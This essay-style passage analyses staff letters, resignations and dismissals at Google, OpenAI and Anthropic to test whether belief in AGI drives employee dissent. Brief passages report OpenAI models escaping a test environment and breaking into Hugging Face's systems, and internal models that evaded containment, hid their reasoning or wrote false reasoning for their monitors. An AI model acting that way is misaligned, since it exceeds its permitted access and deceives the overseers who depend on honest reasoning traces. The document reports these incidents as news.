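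But even 4,000 signatures might not have been enough in 2026. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so Google could say it was only doing what its rivals did. It had also seen the Pentagon label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and order defence contractors to stop using its products. And Maven was a separate project that engineers could refuse to join. Now the Pentagon was buying access to Gemini, the same family of models that Google uses everywhere else, so an engineer who wanted to avoid military work would have had to stop improving Gemini.

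Beliefs about future AI played some part in the second protest. The DeepMind researcher told Nolan that current models were too large and slow to run inside a drone, and was more worried about the precedent being set for better models. Someone who expects little progress would find that argument weak, but could still object to surveillance, which is already feasible.

### OpenAI's staff in 2023 and 2024

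The most successful staff letter at any AI company supported a chief executive. OpenAI's board fired Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By Monday, staff were demanding that the remaining directors reinstate him and resign, and warning that they might otherwise join him at Microsoft.

Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reports that about 500 people signed at first and more than 700 had signed by Monday afternoon. Counts differ because reporters checked at different times. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) gives the highest count, 747 out of 770, or 97%, by the end of Monday. By that Friday, Altman had his job back, but Hetzner's *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* (2023) was describing fears that staff might leave anyway.

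Signers risked little by threatening to quit. SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis* quotes them as writing that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone at OpenAI. They also said only that they *may* quit, according to askhoma's *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*, a copy of Wired's report. The threat was never tested, so we don't know how many would have left.

Mission belief alone can't explain why 97% of staff signed. In a 2020 vote, only half of OpenAI's staff expected AGI within 15 years, and the company had since hired many people to sell and support its products. Commitment to the mission also wasn't a clear reason to side with Altman. OpenAI's board controlled a nonprofit whose duty was to humanity, not to investors. The signers complained that the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". A committed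 employee could have found that outrageous, because less careful people might build AGI if the team scattered, or could have thought the board was doing its job.

Nearly everyone had the same financial reason to sign. OpenAI had been preparing to let staff sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and Altman's removal put the sale in doubt. Suppose an engineer expected to sell $1 million of shares if he returned and nothing if he didn't. Signing took a minute and committed her to nothing, and if it raised the chance of his return by just a tenth of a percentage point, it was worth $1,000 to her.

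Peer pressure must have grown as the day went on. If the first 505 signers came from a staff of 770, then 265 people had yet to sign, and 242 of them (91%) signed by the end of Monday. These later signers knew that most of their colleagues had signed and that Altman might soon be their boss again. They could also guess that colleagues would notice the few missing names. The first 500 signatures are therefore better evidence of conviction than the last 200.

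Many of them may also have signed out of loyalty to Altman, but the letter doesn't show how many, because a loyal employee and one who wanted to sell her shares would have signed the same text. Even Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it after voting as a director to remove Altman. Money and peer pressure would probably have been enough to get close to 97% of staff to sign. A record of when each person signed and how many shares they held would help test this. If recent hires with almost no shares signed as early as everyone else, money would look less important.

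The episode is the best support for Bahat's claim that scarce technical staff have power over their bosses, although the staff used that power to reinstate a boss against the wishes of the people whose job was to restrain him.

Seven months later, in June 2024, a far smaller group of 13 current and former AI company employees took the opposite side in a public letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo et al., 2024). Eleven of them were current or former OpenAI employees. The four who still worked there all signed anonymously and made up at most 0.5% of its staff.

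They wanted AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, set up an anonymous way to raise concerns, support open criticism, and not punish people who go public when internal channels fail (Newsio, 2024). They argued that existing whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them didn't involve breaking the law.

The signers had little to gain personally and could have lost a lot. Warren and Trahan (2024), two members of Congress, wrote in a letter to Altman that OpenAI had routinely threatened to take away shares departing staff had already earned if they criticised the company. A current employee who gave her name might also have lost her job.

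Thirteen signatures under those conditions may be better evidence of conviction than the 747 in November, but they are almost no evidence of how many colleagues agreed. William Saunders, who signed by name, told a Senate committee that he resigned because he had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI on its own (Saunders, 2024). Like Ana, he took AGI seriously and didn't trust the company to build it. The letter brought its signers attention in Congress, but no strike or mass departure accompanied it to force the companies to agree.

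### A statement the bosses signed

In July 2026, more than a thousand AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement in which they warned that companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun human control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI down, in case the world ever needs them. They didn't ask any company to slow down now.

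The statement appeared days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It had 1,134 signers on the first day, according to Stan (2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and 1,324 by early August, according to Willison.

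Signing it put few people at odds with their employer. Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even so, akrolsmir (2026) found in a copy of *Pacing the Frontier* that 267 of the first 1,134 signers (24%) withheld their names from the public list. They may have worried more about strangers online or a future employer than about their manager.

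Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, compared the number of signatures with the number of staff listed on LinkedIn, and thezvi published the results in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

| Company | Signers on 28 July | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough. LinkedIn showed more people at Anthropic in July than the company employed in September, so Anthropic's true share is probably a little over 10%. The count for Google may include signers from outside DeepMind, which would make DeepMind's share lower than 1.9%. OpenAI's total later reached 394, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

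We would expect Anthropic's lead if its culture interviews select for people who worry about AI, or if people are more willing to sign something their chief executive has signed. Yet about nine in ten Anthropic employees did not sign, although their leaders approved and they could have signed anonymously. Fear of their bosses can't have been the reason for most of them. Presumably some disagreed, while others were busy, didn't hear about it in time or dislike petitions. We should therefore be careful about treating missing names on other letters as a sign of disagreement.

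The signers also held different beliefs. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Laura Weidinger of Google began her comment with "If it's true that AI will be as transformational as electricity", which a sceptic could accept. Nate Soares, who leads a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, complained that the phrase "emerging risks" could cover both models that hack other companies and machines that replace humanity. thezvi agreed that the wording was ambiguous but approved of this, because it let more people sign. It probably did, but it also means that the number of signers can't be taken as a count of people who expect a catastrophe.

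### Which protests got results

The staff who got their way had something that their employer couldn't easily do without.

| Protest | Staff who signed | Position of company leaders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Almost 5% of Google | Opposed at first | Google let the contract end |
| Altman's return, 2023 | 97% of OpenAI | Executives in favour, board opposed | Altman returned |
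| "Right to Warn", 2024 | At most 0.5% of OpenAI, plus former staff | They were the ones under criticism | Attention in Congress |
| Google's Pentagon deal, 2026 | About 0.5% of Google | Opposed | Google kept the deal |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | About 10% of Anthropic, 3% of OpenAI | In favour at both | No company decision was at stake |

In 2023 OpenAI's directors could have lost nearly all their staff to a partner that had offered to hire everyone. In 2018 Google had little to lose by giving up one contract, and doing so could help it keep engineers it wanted. By 2026 Google's leaders seem to have thought that refusing the Pentagon would do more harm than upsetting 1,000 employees. These considerations did not depend on what the staff believed about AGI.

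Google's staff also seem readier to organise over military work than over the dangers of automated AI research. About 1,000 of them signed a letter opposing the Pentagon deal, against their leaders' wishes, while only about 200 had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by the end of its first day. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the military letter went to people across the company and had more time to collect names. But it suggests that a company could hire only AGI sceptics and still face organised opposition from its staff.

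It is harder to say whether staff chosen for their commitment to a mission would resist their own leaders. Anthropic screens hardest for that commitment, but its staff did not oppose its leaders in any of these letters. Its leaders had already refused the Pentagon in that dispute, and they signed the July statement. At OpenAI, far more people signed the July statement, which the company had endorsed, than the February letter against a Pentagon deal. That may reflect deference, though the company had grown and the subject was different.

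A coming vote at Google DeepMind should be better evidence than any of the letters. In May 2026 two unions asked Google to recognise them on behalf of about 1,000 DeepMind staff in Britain, Fortune (2026) reported. Google declined but offered talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). On 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, which settles such disputes, to allow a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google replied that it had listened to staff on both sides and acted in good faith.

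Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that by 1 December about 1,200 London staff were expecting to vote soon. Two organisers told her that much of the campaign grew out of concern about the Israeli military's use of DeepMind's technology in Gaza. They want a contract that lets people refuse work on ethical grounds, including work on technology that lets armies automate killing. Such a right would make refusing safer for an engineer who now risks her job if she refuses alone.

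In a secret ballot, employees don't have to wait for others to sign or worry about who will see their names, and the count includes people who vote no. But the vote will be about a union, so some employees who hate the military contracts may vote no because they dislike unions more, and others may vote yes because they want better pay. The request Google turned down in May was for bargaining over pay, hours and holiday, so even a clear win wouldn't by itself give anyone the right to refuse military work.

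## When individuals dissent, resign or are dismissed

People who resign or are dismissed usually give their own reasons, whereas letters and ballots show only how many people agree with a text that somebody else wrote. Some of those who left also gave up a lot of money. From their reasons, we can often tell whether they doubted that AGI was coming, or expected it and objected to what their employer was doing about it. Most people in the best-known cases were believers, but reporters are more likely to cover a believer's warning than a sceptic's change of job.

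### OpenAI in the spring of 2024

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. Less than a year later, both had left and OpenAI had closed the team, saying that other research groups would take over the work.

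OpenAI had already fired two researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. They were Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had worked on safety for a time. Aschenbrenner, who expected AGI by about 2027, gave his side in a podcast interview that June. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to keep spies from stealing its models, and he shared it with the board after a serious incident. Human resources then gave him an official warning, as thezvi recounts in *OpenAI #8*. Before firing him, OpenAI questioned him about his views on safety and about the team's loyalty to the company.

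He says the alleged leak was a document of safety ideas that he had sent to outside researchers for comment. When he asked which part was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. If he is right, OpenAI fired a believer partly for telling outsiders what it was preparing for. OpenAI later told The New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

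Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, resigned the same month. Fortune (2024) reported that he believed OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI but not ready "to handle all that entails". He described a chilling effect on colleagues who tried to publish research about the risks, and said that communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was fit to publish. His worries began before the board fired Altman in November 2023, and the exit of three safety-minded directors afterwards largely confirmed them. His position is almost the same as Ana's.

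Leike resigned in mid-May, immediately after Sutskever announced his departure, Fortune (2024) reported. He had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities, and he accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products", according to another Fortune (2024) article. Before the end of the month he had joined Anthropic to continue the same research. He evidently still thought the problem was important and that Anthropic was a better place to work on it.

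Sutskever is harder to classify. When he left, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial, which seems to endorse the company's strategy. But a month later he announced his own company, Safe Superintelligence, so his endorsement may have been weaker than it sounded.

An article in Lawfare argued that these departures were telling because OpenAI was arguably the best place for a leading researcher seriously concerned about AI risk. That argument seems fair for Kokotajlo, who didn't move to a rival, but it is weaker for Leike, since Anthropic could offer him similar work and colleagues.

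### The price of criticism

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity (shares they had already earned). Signers also had to promise not to reveal that the agreement existed. The news site Vox revealed the practice a few days after Leike resigned.

Companies often offer departing staff extra money in return for silence. OpenAI instead threatened to take back pay its departing staff had already earned, which for many was most of their savings. Kokotajlo refused to sign and expected to lose about $1.7 million. His refusal is much stronger evidence of mission commitment than any answer in a job interview, because he thought he was giving up the money.

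The agreements also make it hard to tell why earlier leavers stayed silent. Someone with $2 million at stake would sign unless she valued the freedom to criticise more than that, and few people do. Former employees would therefore have stayed silent whether they were contented or frightened. Sutskever's kind words came before OpenAI dropped the practice, though nobody has shown that he signed such an agreement.

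OpenAI backed down within days. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that the clause embarrassed him. OpenAI then said it would release former employees from the agreements, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. Kokotajlo kept his shares. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who signed the "Right to Warn" letter that June, said the company deserved credit for the change, but that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages". In response to the letter, OpenAI agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline", Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported.

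A hotline is more useful to someone who has seen a colleague break a rule than to someone like Leike, who objected to priorities that his bosses had chosen openly and could defend. By Kokotajlo's count, about half of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the long-term safety of AGI had left OpenAI by August. In October, Brundage resigned over limits on what he could publish, and OpenAI closed the team he had led. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading company was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He and his bosses apparently agreed both that AGI was coming and that they were unprepared for it.

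### Objections that a sceptic could share

Other people left OpenAI over disputes that had little to do with whether AGI is possible or near. Fortune covered Brundage's departure alongside that of Suchir Balaji, a researcher who had left in August 2024 because he thought OpenAI broke copyright law when it trained models on other people's work.

Windows Central, citing Wired, reported that at least two researchers left OpenAI's economic research team in 2025 because they thought the company had become guarded about publishing findings that put AI in a bad light. The team studied how AI affects work and the economy. One of the researchers, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a farewell message that the team was drifting from genuine research towards "functioning as a de facto advocacy arm for OpenAI". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in a memo that a company releasing AI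 had to take responsibility for the results and build solutions as well as describe problems.

Neither the message nor the memo shows what Cunningham thought about AGI. But the dispute suggests that strong claims about AGI may not always benefit AI companies. If AGI is near, large job losses are a real possibility, and a company that wants recruits to believe AGI is near may still not want its own economists to publish warnings about job losses. An economist on that team who took the forecast seriously could cause the company more trouble than a sceptic who expected little to change.

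In January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it fired her because she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denied, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*. Her objection to the product did not depend on any view about AGI. Outsiders have seen no evidence on the discrimination allegation, and the timing, though it may look suspicious, does not establish that she was fired for her dissent.

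A month later OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team, which Joshua Achiam had led since September 2024. The team had six or seven members and promoted the company's mission among staff and the public. OpenAI moved them to other teams, called this a routine reorganisation and made Achiam its "chief futurist". Unlike the end of Superalignment, the closure didn't follow a public quarrel, so it is weak evidence of dissent. But it is relevant to Brundage's complaint about "mission-ignorant" colleagues, because it left OpenAI with one fewer way to teach staff about the mission.

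Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned in March over the Pentagon deal. She objected to the surveillance of Americans without a judge's oversight and to weapons that kill without human authorisation. David, the sceptic who would give up his bonus to keep a harmful model off the market, might have resigned too.

### Two believers at Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He was 27, worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of building a model), and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race towards self-improving superintelligence. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he was leaving the industry.

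Coxon's criticism of the companies' safety work was that it was too weak for the pressure it was under, not that it was fake. He thought researchers who could see the dangers carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. In an interview for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what would come next, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He added that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead.

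That makes Coxon a believer who rejected the strategy, and he gave up his stock by leaving. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees must stay for six before any of their stock vests. Some applicants to Anthropic have had to say how they would feel if their stock went to zero for the sake of safety, and Coxon presumably passed the same culture interview. If the interview is meant to find people who put the mission before money, it seems to have worked in his case, and the company lost him partly for that reason.

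He gave up the first instalment of a grant but hasn't published the grant's value, so the size of his sacrifice is unclear. He also still owns shares in OpenAI. Frightening claims about AI could raise their value, although accusing a company of gambling with everyone's lives is an unlikely way to promote it.

The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right, though he stayed in his job. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment ...".

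Hubinger and Coxon worked at the same company and held much the same view of the danger and of how unprepared everyone is, but they made opposite choices. Mission belief can't explain that. Hubinger presumably thinks the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier, and Coxon doesn't. Their positions also differed. The head of alignment research has some say in what Anthropic does and would lose it by leaving, while a researcher in his fourth month may get a better hearing outside. Mills reports that Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the following day.

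In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman pointed out that when an organisation declines, the people who care most about its quality are often the first to leave, so it loses the members most likely to complain. Anthropic may have that problem. Zarkesh also left in 2026 after losing confidence that the company did more good than harm. But Coxon's exit seems to have encouraged at least one colleague to speak more plainly in public than executives usually do.

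Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested at Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and that Coxon spoke to them. The protesters wanted a ban on using AI to build ever more powerful AI without human direction. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Anthropic replied that it had tried to show a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially.

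### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems that summer, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

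OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the dismissed safety researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It told Forlini there had been a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but gave no specifics (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It also said in a statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

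The three answered on 8 October with a public letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, and with separate posts on X.

| Researcher | What the dispute seems to concern | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, which he says OpenAI told him aloud but not in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and the company was still writing its rules for such an investigation |
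| Balesni | Contact with people outside OpenAI about keeping models easy to monitor | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
| Wang | Her access to an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, she had asked IT to remove it, and she reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes |

The letter doesn't discuss a further allegation. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research. This comes from a separate letter to Altman by 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives, described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). Disappearing messages stop an employer from checking what someone said, but they are also an ordinary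 precaution among people who think a lot about security. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

Both sides could be partly right. The three may have broken a rule, and OpenAI may have enforced it more strictly because of who they were or whom they talked to. Strict information rules are easy to break in a job that consists of working with outsiders, which gives a company a good deal of choice about whom to punish. It would help to know how many other employees broke the same rules in the past year, and what happened to them. The House members asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and wanted an answer by 13 November.

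The three were much less hostile to OpenAI's strategy than Leike was. "Its mission has been central to our lives," Korbak and colleagues wrote, and they counted the company's work with outside auditors that summer among their proudest achievements. They wanted OpenAI to keep a promise Altman had made on 12 September to give independent evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's. They also asked it to stop developing models in ways that make their reasoning harder to monitor. They thought the company was doing several important things right, and in that respect they resemble Esther more than Ana.

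Their main complaint was about the effect on their former colleagues. If conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, they argued, employees have to guess where the line is, and many will keep well away from it. Economists would expect the same, because an employee who can't tell what got her colleagues fired will avoid anything that resembles what they did, including objections the rules allow and things the company wants her to do.

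The letter says former colleagues are afraid to speak. This is plausible, but it is second-hand and comes from people with a grievance. OpenAI could measure the effect by comparing how many concerns staff raised, and how many staff signed their names, in the months before and after October.

### What anonymous staff said in November

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. The report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. The sources said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written a false version of it for the people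 monitoring them.

Some sources thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Several employees said executives no longer understood how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared those executives would choose profits over safety.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because its responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of a model. It added that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. This put Anthropic's spokesperson closer to the employees who wanted to stop training than to those who would accept training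 models but not releasing them. Neither company denied in its reply that staff were worried.

Someone can have this worry without mission belief in the usual sense. Mills notes that the internal models had not yet surpassed people in virtually every field. An engineer who thinks AGI is 20 years off can still watch a model deceive its monitors and conclude that nobody should release it. Most of these sources are probably believers, but the article doesn't group them by when they expect AGI, so it would be a mistake to assume they are all like Ana.

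It also doesn't show how common the worry is. The two companies have roughly 15,000 staff between them, so two dozen people would be less than 0.2% even if all the sources were current employees, and some were outside the companies. "Many" is therefore the sources' impression of their colleagues. Several of them may have been thinking of the same meeting or the same few colleagues. If so, their accounts are weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones would be. However, Hubinger had expressed a similar worry under his own name in September, writing that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

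### Sceptics who left

LeCun is the best-known sceptic to leave an AI company, but he had other reasons to go and could raise a lot of money for his own method. Timnit Gebru's case at Google fits the idea of a silenced sceptic better. In 2020 she co-led a team on the ethics of AI and co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which argued that large language models string together plausible text without understanding it, use a lot of energy and absorb the prejudices in their training data. Google told her to withdraw the paper or take its employees' names off it. She set conditions for staying. Google said it was accepting her resignation, but she says it fired her.

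In February 2021 Google also fired Margaret Mitchell, who had led its Ethical AI team with Timnit Gebru and had worked on the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. Google said she had moved confidential files outside the company. Its stated reason for firing a sceptic about language models was much like the one OpenAI later gave for dismissing believers in AGI.

Google also fired an engineer, Blake Lemoine, for the opposite error. In 2022 he announced that one of its chatbots was sentient. Google called the claim wholly unfounded and said he had broken its rules on product information. These cases suggest that employers react to staff who embarrass them in public, whichever way the staff disagree. But Google wasn't then recruiting people on the promise of AGI, and none of the three cases shows what happens to a sceptic at a company that does.

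A sceptic like Ben would probably leave quietly, because he has nothing urgent to warn the public about. If he tires of hearing that AGI is two years away, he can take a job at a bank, and his colleagues will assume he wanted a change. He might also stay and keep his doubts to himself when AGI comes up at lunch after a talk by the chief executive.

### Dissent that changed a decision

OpenAI has changed course several times after staff or former staff objected.

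| Decision | What staff or former staff did | Who else applied pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing former staff from the exit agreements, May 2024 | Kokotajlo refused to sign, and others complained | The press |
| Keeping OpenAI under its nonprofit's control, May 2025 | Twelve former employees filed a court brief in favour of it | Two state attorneys general, civic groups and Elon Musk |
| Renegotiating the Pentagon deal, March 2026 | Employees objected | Customers |
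| Shelving sexual content in ChatGPT, March 2026 | Beiermeister and others objected inside the company | Investors |

The last entry relies on a Financial Times report that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. If the report is correct, the company did what Beiermeister had wanted, about two months after firing her.

In each case somebody outside the company was pressing for the same outcome, so we can't tell how much the staff achieved alone. The table is also bound to miss the most successful kind of dissent. If an engineer persuades her manager to run one more test and it finds a fault, nobody resigns and no reporter hears of it. Companies could publish examples, but they would have every reason to pick flattering ones.

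Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time, according to the House members' letter, which cites The New York Times. OpenAI built new monitors, something like what the two employees had asked for, only after the damage was public. When the company tested them on a replay of the incident, they flagged it more than 30 hours ahead, Constantin reports.

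The House letter also says that OpenAI has paused the training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. The pause is a far larger concession than any in the table, but it followed a series of security incidents, and there is no public evidence that staff objections caused it.

### Who goes unheard

Case reports over-represent people whose reasons make a good story. Suppose 40 worried believers and 40 sceptics leave an AI company in a year. If one in five of the believers and one in 40 of the sceptics explain their reasons in public, the public record will contain eight believers and one sceptic. A reader would conclude that believers are far more likely to quit, even though equal numbers left.

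The record also underrepresents contented staff. For each researcher who left as Coxon did, there may be dozens who considered the same arguments and stayed, and few of them write an essay about their decision. Hubinger wrote one only in reply to someone else's resignation.

Public critics often leave out the details that would let others judge their claims. When the "Right to Warn" letter appeared, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* remarked that the signers accused OpenAI of recklessness without offering many specifics. Confidentiality agreements may have prevented them from saying more, or they may have had few specifics to offer. Because the letter was partly a complaint about those agreements, it would be unfair to count the missing details against the signers, though the omission doesn't support their claims either.

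Routine exit interviews would give a fairer picture than any number of famous cases. An outside body could ask everyone who leaves a technical job at an AI company the questions from an anonymous staff survey, then publish the totals and the number who refused to answer.
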